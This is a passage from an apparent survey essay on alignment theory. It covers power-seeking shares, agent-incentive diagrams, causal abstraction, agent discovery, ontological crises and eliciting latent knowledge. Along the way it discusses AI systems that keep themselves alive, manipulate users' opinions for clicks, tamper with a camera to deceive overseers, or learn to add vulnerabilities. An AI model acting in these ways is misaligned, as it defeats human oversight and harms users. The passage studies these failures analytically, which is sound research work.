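| Final state | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 |

The rule also covers a partial loss of control. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first forces the agent to flip either pixel 1 or pixel 2 at every later step, instead of killing it, and both observations and states record this restriction. The restricted agent has $2^{49}$ observation histories, so the free agent has $2^{49}$ copies of that set, or about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$. If we count final states instead, the restricted agent can reach two and the free agent eight, which gives only four copies and a share of at least 4/5.

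Small changes to the final state matter too. With 51 steps instead of 50, a living agent can finish with only pixel 1 black, the same image a dead agent is left with. If the final state didn't record whether the agent was alive, flipping pixel 2 first would be at least as good for every reward function.

### When the tendency disappears

Turner adds that if each observation includes the agent's previous action, an observation history contains the same information as an action-observation history, so the middle row of the table becomes the same as the top row.

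Turner says the tendency also disappears if the world's dynamics are time-reversible and the agent observes the whole world, because the state then contains a record of the agent's actions. ofer's example of a state that includes every atom works the same way. If the agent sees only part of the world, reversibility isn't enough, because the record may lie in the part it can't see.

Reversibility makes the tendency vanish only if the state preserves the actions themselves, as it might if it included the agent's own machinery. In the pixel environment, the agent sees the full state, and anyone who knows which action it took can work out the previous state from the current one. The share for final states is still 8/9 rather than 1/2, because flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the final image doesn't reveal the sequence.

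Randomness can make the comparison impossible. Suppose every plan after pixel 1 leads to one of two equally likely histories, and every plan after pixel 2 leads to one of three. Rearranging histories can't turn an even chance of two outcomes into an even chance of three, so the rule gives no result.

### From utilities to preferences

Turner extends the counts to agents described by preferences instead of numbers. Let $\phi$ be a rearrangement of the outcomes, and write $L \prec M$ if the agent prefers lottery $M$ to lottery $L$. The rearranged ordering is defined by

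$$L \prec_\phi M \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \phi(L) \prec \phi(M).$$

If $u$ represents the original ordering, the right-hand side means that $\phi(M)$ has higher expected utility than $\phi(L)$. Equivalently, $M$ has higher expected utility than $L$ under the rearranged function $u(\phi(\cdot))$. Rearranging a coherent ordering therefore rearranges its utility function. That function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which don't affect which option is best, so every share in the table carries over to coherent preferences.

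This makes Shah's and Grace's positions easier to reconcile. Coherent preferences over action-observation histories give no reason to expect an agent to keep itself alive, but coherent preferences over observations or final states give some reason if rearrangements are about equally likely, which is the same disputed assumption as before.

### Which description suits which agent?

A program that plays chess by scoring positions has a goal about states, because the score doesn't depend on how a position came about. Some history still matters under the rules of chess, such as whether the king has moved, so a careful programmer includes it in the position. A planner that scores its entire camera footage has a goal about observation histories. Judging by the table, an arbitrary goal of this kind would almost always favour keeping control of the camera's surroundings.

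Goals about actions suit an agent whose overseer judges the actions themselves rather than their consequences. They can also express prohibitions. For example, a designer could give utility 0 to any history in which the agent disables its off switch, and otherwise let utility depend on the last state. A reward on states can't do this unless the state records who disabled the switch. The prohibition is narrow, though, since the agent might still talk a person into disabling the switch for it.

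Action-observation histories are the best domain for expressing goals because they include every goal a designer might want. They are a poor domain for predicting goals because they also include a huge number that reward arbitrary twitching. Grace thinks that real AI systems are more likely to start out caring about ordinary things such as money and clicks. If so, counting goals over states probably gives better predictions, as long as the states are coarse. If the states record every atom, the count again includes many goals that reward twitching.

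All these shares describe agents that choose optimally. Turner has since called the pixel result correct in its narrow technical claims but irrelevant in practice to AI alignment, because reward mainly serves to update a network during training, and the network needn't adopt it as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli consider a wider range of decision-makers, from optimal ones to ones that learn from experience. They show that decision-makers tend to seek power as long as they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another. This tendency still depends on how outcomes are described. Training that can redirect a system towards any final image would favour survival, but training that can redirect it towards any exact sequence of actions need not, because a dead agent has as many of those sequences as a living one.

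## Do incentives, and agency itself, depend on the variables in a causal model?

The theorems about power describe tendencies across many goals, but engineers building a particular system usually know what it will maximise and want to know what else it might influence along the way. For example, a program that picks posts for a website to get clicks might learn to change its users' opinions, because people with certain opinions click more.

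In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which consist of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that one variable can directly affect another, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities (whose sum the agent maximises), and the rest describe the environment. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The post-picking program has five variables.

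| Variable | What directly affects it |
|---|---|
| Original opinions | Nothing in the diagram |
| User model | Original opinions |
| Posts (decision) | User model |
| Influenced opinions | Original opinions, posts |
| Clicks (utility) | Posts, influenced opinions |

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its influence on $X$, taken by itself, makes a difference to its expected utility. Formally, every optimal policy must satisfy

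$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

for some decision $d$, given what the agent knows. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it has under $d$ while the agent still did what its policy recommends.

Suppose a calm user clicks on political posts with probability 0.5 and on other posts with probability 0.6. Political posts make the user agitated, and an agitated user clicks on them with probability 0.8, so the program shows political posts. If the user had seen the same posts but stayed calm, the probability of a click would have been only 0.5. The 0.3 difference comes from the change in the user's opinions, so the program has an incentive to control those opinions.

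Everitt and colleagues prove that one can test for such incentives without knowing any probabilities. A diagram allows an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Here, a path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. Original opinions also affect clicks, but the posts can't change them, so there is no incentive to control them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that the test can show that an incentive is absent or possible, but not that it is present. If calm and agitated users happened to click at the same rates, there would be no incentive to influence opinions, even though the path would remain.

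Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead, calculated from the posts and the user model. Influenced opinions then have no causal path to the utility. The prediction is about the user before they see the posts. Political posts therefore score 0.5 and other posts score 0.6, so the program shows the other posts.

### Merging the opinions, or leaving them out

A modeller could also describe the user with a single variable, "opinions". Posts affect opinions, opinions affect the user model, and the user model affects predicted clicks. The path is back, and with it the incentive that the redesign was meant to remove. (The merged diagram also contains a loop, because the user model informs the choice of posts. Deleting that arrow makes the diagram valid and can't affect the test, since a path that starts at the decision never needs to return to it.)

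| Opinions in the diagram | Reward for real clicks | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original and influenced, separately | Incentive to change influenced opinions | No incentive to change them |
| One merged variable | Incentive | Incentive |
| None | Can't be stated | Can't be stated |

Merging variables can create paths but never break them, so it can cause false alarms in this test but can't hide an incentive. Leaving a variable out is more dangerous because it can hide one. With the original reward, the program still shows political posts and agitates the user, but the diagram has only an arrow from posts to clicks.

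The incentive in the merged diagram would be real if the program instead updated its user model every night and maximised its total over many days. Monday's influenced opinions would then be Tuesday's original ones, so Monday's posts could affect Tuesday's predictions. A diagram with separate variables for each day would contain this path too.

### When a coarse causal model is faithful

Deciding whether the merged diagram is wrong, or merely less detailed, requires a standard for comparing causal models. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, base theirs on interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Let $\tau$ turn each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one, and let $\omega$ match each allowed fine intervention $i$ with a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact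 transformation of the fine model if, for every $i$,

$$\tau\big(P_{\text{fine}}^{\,i}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,\omega(i)}.$$

Intervening in the fine model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as intervening directly in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must also have at least one fine counterpart, and $\omega$ must respect the order in which one intervention extends another.

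Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients diets to raise or lower it. Some studies found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective, and diets differ in how they change each one.

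Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give a simplified numerical example of this. LDL and HDL vary independently around 0 with equal variance, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Without any intervention, a person whose total cholesterol is one unit higher has on average half a unit more of each, so a model fitted to the total predicts a score 0.5 higher. Jørgensen and colleagues calculate the effect of raising LDL, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

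| Diet | Change in total | Predicted score | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Raises HDL by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Raises each by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Raise total cholesterol by one" therefore has no single meaning. The coarse model is accurate only for diets that split the rise equally, much as an average over merged states is accurate only for certain weights. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) describes the same problem as a contradiction, because the total cannot change while every component keeps its old value. The modeller therefore has to choose which component will change.

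Summing or averaging variables is sometimes valid. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller may replace many causes with their average, and many outcomes with theirs, if the effects are linear and each cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. Cholesterol fails the second condition because the effects are 2 and −1.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformation is too permissive, because the modeller can choose $\omega$ freely. One of their examples amounts to two models of a switch and a lamp. In the first, the lamp copies the switch, and in the second, the two are unconnected. If the only interventions allowed are setting the switch in the first model and setting both to the same position in the second, the results always match. Each model is therefore an exact transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal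 link.

Beckers and Halpern therefore use $\tau$ to determine which interventions correspond. Fixing some fine variables leaves a set of possible fine states, which $\tau$ maps to a set of coarse states. If fixing some coarse variables leaves exactly that set, the two interventions correspond. Otherwise the fine intervention has no coarse counterpart. In the lamp example, setting the switch must now correspond to setting only the switch, and the two models no longer agree.

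Their example of a good abstraction is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, whose members respond alike to two advertisements. The coarse model has variables for the advertisements, each group's total and the winner. It can represent running an advertisement or fixing all the votes in a group, but not fixing one person's vote, because the group's total could still take many values.

In this example, each coarse variable summarises its own group of fine variables. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from technicalities, every abstraction has this form if it allows all interventions on the coarse variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions that don't have this form.

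The merged diagram of the post-picking program fails for the same reason as total cholesterol. Changing a user's original opinions changes the predicted clicks, but changing the influenced opinions doesn't, so an intervention on "opinions" has no single effect. The incentive reappears because of the merger. The diagram without opinions can be perfectly faithful. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without loops, a modeller can drop any variable that no allowed intervention touches and still get the rest right. But a faithful diagram can still leave out variables that people care about.

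It also depends on which real actions count as which interventions. A defender of the total cholesterol model could say that the LDL diet didn't test it, because the diet also affected heart disease directly. Jørgensen and colleagues show that if this defence is always available, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the undisturbed data. They prove that several reasonable-looking requirements for matching actions to interventions together imply this, so researchers have to give up at least one of them.

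One option is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. Suppose two of the three positions on the left have a reward. A coarse model gives "go left" a two-thirds chance of a reward, but a person who walks to one of those two positions is certain to get it. The model is right if "go left" can only mean picking one of the three positions at random, which in effect fixes their weights.

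### Finding agents by experiment

So far the modeller has decided in advance which variable is the agent's decision. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify it by experiment. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

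Adding a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable makes this testable. The mechanism variable describes how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. For example, suppose a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

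1. Change one mechanism at a time, in a way the mouse can learn about, and hold the others fixed. If the cheese is usually on the left, or the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, the mouse switches to going left.
2. Make finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. Finding the cheese affects nothing further in the model, and the mouse responds to changes in it, so that variable is a utility.
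3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to anything, so its choice was a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure labels every variable correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to changes. Another assumption excludes agents with a shared utility. When a robot and a person pursue the same goal, the procedure wrongly labels them as a single agent.

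Mechanisms also expose an ambiguity in the redesigned post-picking program. Suppose the engineers train the click predictor on past users whose opinions had shifted in response to posts. The predictor may then give political posts 0.8, the agitated user's value, and the program will go back to showing them. The diagram has the same variables and arrows as before, but the way people respond to posts now affects the formula for predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues had warned against training the predictor this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision's depends on another mechanism.

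### How the verdict changes with the variables

A simple example from Kenton and colleagues has three variables, a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

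The thermometer is a means, a decision or a goal depending on what else is in the model. These classifications don't contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between models. In a model that includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how the builder turns blueprints into thermometers, while in a model without it, the mechanism is the whole process that leads to a particular thermometer, including the designer's choice.

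Other choices of variables do change whether there is an agent at all. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues usually count the training of a reinforcement learner as an agent, but not the fixed policy that training produces.

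Incentives can also appear when a causal diagram is made coarser. In a common design called actor-critic, one component, the critic, scores the possible actions, and another, the actor, chooses the action with the best score. The actor only follows the scores, and the critic's only objective is to make them accurate. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, so the single-agent test for incentives isn't suitable. Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser diagram with one agent that chooses actions to get reward, and the test does find the incentive in that diagram.

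*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent only when the modeller includes the mechanisms as variables, even though the causal model is essentially the same without them. It proposes a measure that works in ordinary causal models and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the modeller still has to choose the ordinary variables.

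### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the much more general claim that agency depends on a reference frame. They take four conditions for agency, largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires a prior commitment. Together these commitments form the frame.

| Condition | What the frame must settle | Example |
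|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where the boundary lies | A person feeling their way with a stick, counted with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | The verdicts of *Discovering Agents* depend on this |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 °C could have the goal of setting 20 °C |
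| It adapts | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but the policy itself never changes |

The argument about goals resembles Shah's point that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. Abel and colleagues add that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with all behaviour, so an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to identify a system's goal. They describe their argument as philosophical and do not give a proof, define a frame formally, or say how to choose one.

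Abel and colleagues seem right that nobody can test for agency without making such commitments, but their repeated claim that the commitments are arbitrary is less convincing. Merging the user's opinions was also a modeller's choice, but comparing the effects of interventions shows that it was a bad one. It also doesn't follow that a different frame will change the verdict on every system. People adapt to new consequences under a wide range of boundaries and variables, and Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents.

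Agency can be relative to a frame and still be objective, as speed is. A train has different speeds relative to the ground and to another train, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once the variables and interventions are fixed, the mouse either changes direction when the cheese moves or it doesn't. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective and not of the system, and so not objective. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) holds that its own measures of agency are objective even though they depend on the chosen variables and time horizons. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary observer effect, and compares systems only under matching choices.

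If dependence on a description meant that agency was not objective, the same objection would apply to causation. According to *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025), on the standard account of causation in terms of interventions, whether an experiment reveals a causal relation depends on how coarsely the experimenter describes the system.

However, Kagan and colleagues are right that something is missing. Physics has rules for converting speeds between frames, but Abel and colleagues offer none for agency. Without such rules, two researchers who disagree about a thermostat can't always tell whether they disagree about the device or have only chosen different frames. Causal abstraction could fill part of this gap, because it can show whether two models agree about the effects of interventions.

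Kagan and colleagues propose a criterion for agency based on how a system processes information. Class I systems respond to inputs without memory. Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect their responses, but their rules stay fixed. Class III systems change their own rules through their activity, which Kagan and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for agency.

This criterion also depends on the choice of states. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for on/off control. Whether a device belongs in Class II or Class III can also depend on what we count as its state. For example, a device might multiply each input by a number $w$ and increase $w$ slightly after every large output. If we treat $w$ as part of the device's rule, the rule changes with experience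 and the device is in Class III. If we treat $w$ as part of its internal state, the rule is always "multiply by the stored number, then update it", and the device is in Class II.

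## What becomes of a goal when the agent's model of the world is replaced?

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers wrote its goal as a utility function on the states of its first model of the world, or ontology. If the agent later adopts a better model, that function is undefined on all the new states, and the agent can't plan until it has a utility function for them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, the new states may not include atoms.

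A goal is easy to carry over if each state in the new model belongs to a single state in the old one, because the new state can take the old state's utility. But a new theory may divide the world differently, so that one new state overlaps several old ones, and then there is no single old state whose utility it can take.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal on the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, works this way by maximising a reward signal in its inputs. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their causal models, also avoids the crisis, by making utility a variable in the model and assuming that the agent can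 always observe it. The paper describes this assumption as perhaps reasonable.

### A map from the new states to the old

De Blanc's own method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A table $T^x$ gives the transition probabilities for each action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) share the same actions and readings, because these belong to the agent's body. The method has four steps.

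1. Look for a map $\phi$ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\psi$ in the other direction. (De Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ for the second map, though it needn't be a true inverse.)
2. Test the maps by a detour. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in reverse, and compare the sensor readings too.
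3. Choose the two maps that make the total mismatch as small as possible:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, $U_1(s) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s)\, U_0(s_0)$.

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over states. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is $\sum p \ln (p/q)$, which is 0 when they agree and infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, but the description in words gives the version above.)

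De Blanc tried the method on one example, an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the maps by making small improvements from random starting values. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave the following result.

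| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might instead stand one step short. In the old corridor, the right end was also three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, the right end is square 5 and the square three steps from the left end is square 4, and the utility function doesn't specify which one the programmers meant. The method picks square 5 because it looks and behaves like the old end, and it would pick the same map whatever the goal was.

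Averaging can also give doubtful values. If old square 2 had been worth 1 and old square 3 worth −1, the new middle square would be worth about 0.007, although nobody has any information about whether it is good, bad or neutral. And since an average lies between the extremes, no state in the new model could be valued above the best state of the old model or below the worst. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models.

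### How the criterion differs from bisimulation

De Blanc describes the criterion as a combination of bisimulation and Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the criterion compares sensor readings and does not use utility until the maps are fixed, whereas the bisimulations in the earlier sections compare rewards. The criterion also penalises an exact bisimulation if one model is finer than the other.

For example, suppose the delivery robot moves from the plain five-state model to the seven-state model with a log, and its sensors show its location but not the log. The natural $\phi$ drops the log, so the detour through the plain model loses it too, and a prediction of "Off, log LL" comes back spread over all three versions of Off. Even with the best spread, the total mismatch is $\ln 7 + 6 \ln (7/3)$, or about 7, instead of 0.

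The utility that this map transfers is still sensible, since each version of Off keeps the old value of 0.5. Jeffrey's formula did not determine the value of each version. Using the map to set these values amounts to assuming that the agent is indifferent to everything its old model left out.

### Two perfect maps with opposite goals

The method can fail badly when the old model has a symmetry. Suppose an agent's only action is to press a button that toggles a lamp behind a wall, and its sensors show nothing. The old model has the states On and Off, with utilities 1 and 0. The new model describes the wiring instead. Its states are "switch up" and "switch down", and pressing the button switches between them.

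| Map | Switch up means | Switch down means | Mismatch | Utilities of up and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | On | Off | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Second | Off | On | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Undecided | On or Off, half each | On or Off, half each | 2.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The first two maps are both perfect, but they transfer opposite goals. The undecided map is the only one of the three that reflects what the agent knows about the lamp, and the criterion rules it out. A program that starts from random values would therefore settle on one of the two perfect maps, and chance would determine whether the agent then pursued its old goal or the reverse.

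Weak evidence may not be enough for a program to find the best map. Suppose the sensor reports light with probability 0.51 when the lamp is on and 0.49 when it is off, and the new model gives the same probabilities for up and down. The second map now has a mismatch of about 0.003, so the first is the single best map. But every small change to the second map worsens its score, so a program that improves the maps in small steps can get stuck there.

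The agent's beliefs might break the tie. If it was 90 per cent sure the lamp was on, and under the new model it is 90 per cent sure the switch is up, the first map is more plausible. De Blanc's method can't use these beliefs, because it requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the problem of specifying an agent, with as much computing power as it needs, that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems very clear, since the amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that the problem is still difficult because the programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it.

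Programmers can't directly give AIXI a goal about diamonds. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its inputs. The programmers can read the predictions, but they have no general rule for identifying which parts of an arbitrary program represent diamonds. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would only give it a reason to put those pictures in front of its camera.

Suppose the programmers instead allow only hypotheses about universes made of classical atoms, in which carbon atoms are easy to count. Because the real universe is quantum-mechanical, the simplest classical explanation of quantum experiments may be a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation it imagines, and it isn't obvious what it would do in the real world.

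We could describe this agent as not believing in universes made of quarks, or as believing in them but not caring what happens there. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, because a universe with probability 0 adds nothing to any action's expected utility, and a universe with constant utility adds the same amount to every action.

Common sense suggests redefining carbon as any nucleus with six protons. Arbital points out that this definition also settles questions that did not arise under the old one, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. People face a similar question when they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Whether to care about chimpanzees as we care about people is a question about values, and comparing the two models' predictions would not answer it.

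The page suggests several remedies:

- Restrict the agent to a language of hypotheses in which objects and causes are easy to find. The best hypothesis in that language might still be a simulation of something written in another, as with the classical atoms.
- Describe the structure of diamond and search each new model for a match. This works only if the programmers can guess roughly how the model will represent it.
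- Define diamonds as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures, and ask the programmers about doubtful cases. But an agent that defines programmers by their carbon atoms might lose track of them too.

A commenter on the page replied that the last worry is overblown, because whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. The commenter thought the whole problem was an artifact of the diamond example, which makes it tempting to write a goal directly into a model of the world. This seems right for goals written by hand, but a goal learned from people starts out in terms of their models.

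### Values about things a person only infers

John Wentworth addresses that difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about latent variables, which are things they infer using their models and don't sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. As with the ghosts in Wentworth's earlier comment on impact measures, people want these things to be a certain way in reality, though some may exist only in a person's model. The problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do.

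Two obvious ways of learning values run into this problem. An AI could show someone pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. The person would mark down worlds with visible mass graves but miss killings that the pictures don't show, so the AI might conclude that people prefer hidden genocides to visible ones. The AI could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions. But people can't foresee all the effects of those actions, and some actions may have no place in their model of the world, as genetic engineering had none in premodern thought. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because someone can care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

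An AI that adopts the person's model will therefore make bad predictions, but if it keeps its own model, the person's values may not be defined in that model. Wentworth does think some latent variables have real counterparts. The pattern that people call a tree recurs in many places, and learning about one tree helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern.

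### Translation or imitation?

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) recast the problem as one about training. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans produce a good video by tampering with the camera. Since the AI predicted the video correctly, its model presumably represents the tampering somewhere. The engineers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

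To make the problem precise, the report supposes that the AI and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The AI's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". A good reporter, which the report calls the direct translator, finds the diamond among the points and picks the matching value. A bad one, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video.

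The engineers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers. They differ when a plan is too clever for people to follow, just as the two maps of the lamp agree on every prediction but not on the goal. Christiano and colleagues tried to make training favour the other reporter by penalising some feature of the human simulator, and then looked, for each penalty, for a case in which it would fail.

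| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of the person | With a large enough AI model, translation is more complex still |
| Penalise computing time | The translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached | The training questions may be easy to answer within the person's model |
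| Penalise use of the AI's later calculations | The AI works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | If a robber disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Penalise reporters that work with many AI models | A translator fits only one model's variables | The simulator can check for that model and talk nonsense with any other |
| Check answers for consistency across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A more elaborate simulator can learn to look consistent |

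Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the AI thinks, so they reject a proposal if they can find one possible counterexample. Their counterexamples show that none of these penalties is guaranteed to work, but not that the penalties would usually fail. For practical use, they suggest training many reporters with different penalties and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering.

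The report makes a similar objection to de Blanc's criterion. Suppose that in one state of the new model the diamond is gone and the camera has been rigged to show it in place. Mapping this state to "diamond safe" is wrong, but it scores well because it reproduces everything the person expects to see.

### How exact does the translation have to be?

Christiano and colleagues want correct answers only to questions that would be unambiguous to someone who knew what had happened. They hope this is enough to keep people safe while people work out the harder questions themselves, so an AI wouldn't have to decide what to think about chimpanzees. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, someone asked where an automatic method would get information about values if translation needs it and the training data contain only answers to factual questions. Leaving the contested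 cases to people avoids this difficulty, provided the AI can recognise them.

Even a mistaken concept may have a usable translation. The report gives the example of people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the people's only explanation for such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present. If a terrorist poisoned all ten, it should say that it wasn't. "Miasma" is thus translated as whatever usually causes such clusters. Christiano and colleagues consider such cases too vague to count against a method, and the rule does have limits. If old pipes cause the noises that someone attributes to ghosts, the same rule translates "ghosts" as the pipes, but this doesn't tell anyone how to pursue the goal of making the ghosts happy.

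In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when a person's ratings are enough to recover that person's values. They describe the person's ontology as a list of features. A course of events has each feature to some degree, and its value is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. The person rates what they believe they saw, which may differ from what happened.

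In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code by their vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Only one piece has a security vulnerability, and the evaluator doesn't notice it. The ratings determine the evaluator's weights for the other three features, but they are consistent with any weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. An AI trained on these ratings might therefore learn to add vulnerabilities. If the modeller wrongly assumed that the evaluator had noticed the vulnerability, the ratings would imply a weight of exactly 0.

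The modeller can solve the problem by adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. Apart from that vulnerability, this piece and the one with the unnoticed flaw look the same to the evaluator, so the difference between their ratings is the missing weight. The evaluator's mistake then does no harm, as long as the modeller knows about it.

In practice nobody has a full list of a person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace such a list if a linear function translates the model's features into the person's and also matches the person's beliefs about what they observed. The richer model must also leave no ambiguity, which is harder because it has more weights to determine. Four well-chosen ratings are enough for four features, but a model with a thousand features might need a thousand ratings.

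Lang and Forré suggest taking the richer features from the internal representations of large AI models, since researchers have found linear maps from these representations to concepts that people recognise. They call the proposal preliminary and don't test it. It depends on the AI model having features from which the person's features can be built, whereas Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee that one agent's latent variables are a function of another's.

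## Does the environment single out one right set of states?

Carrying a goal from one model to another would be easier if the environment alone determined the right states, because every accurate model could then be translated into the same one. Several theorems each show that exactly one division of an environment into states meets some natural condition. But each theorem also assumes something besides the environment, such as a reward or a set of sensors, and changing that can change the division.

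### The finest description

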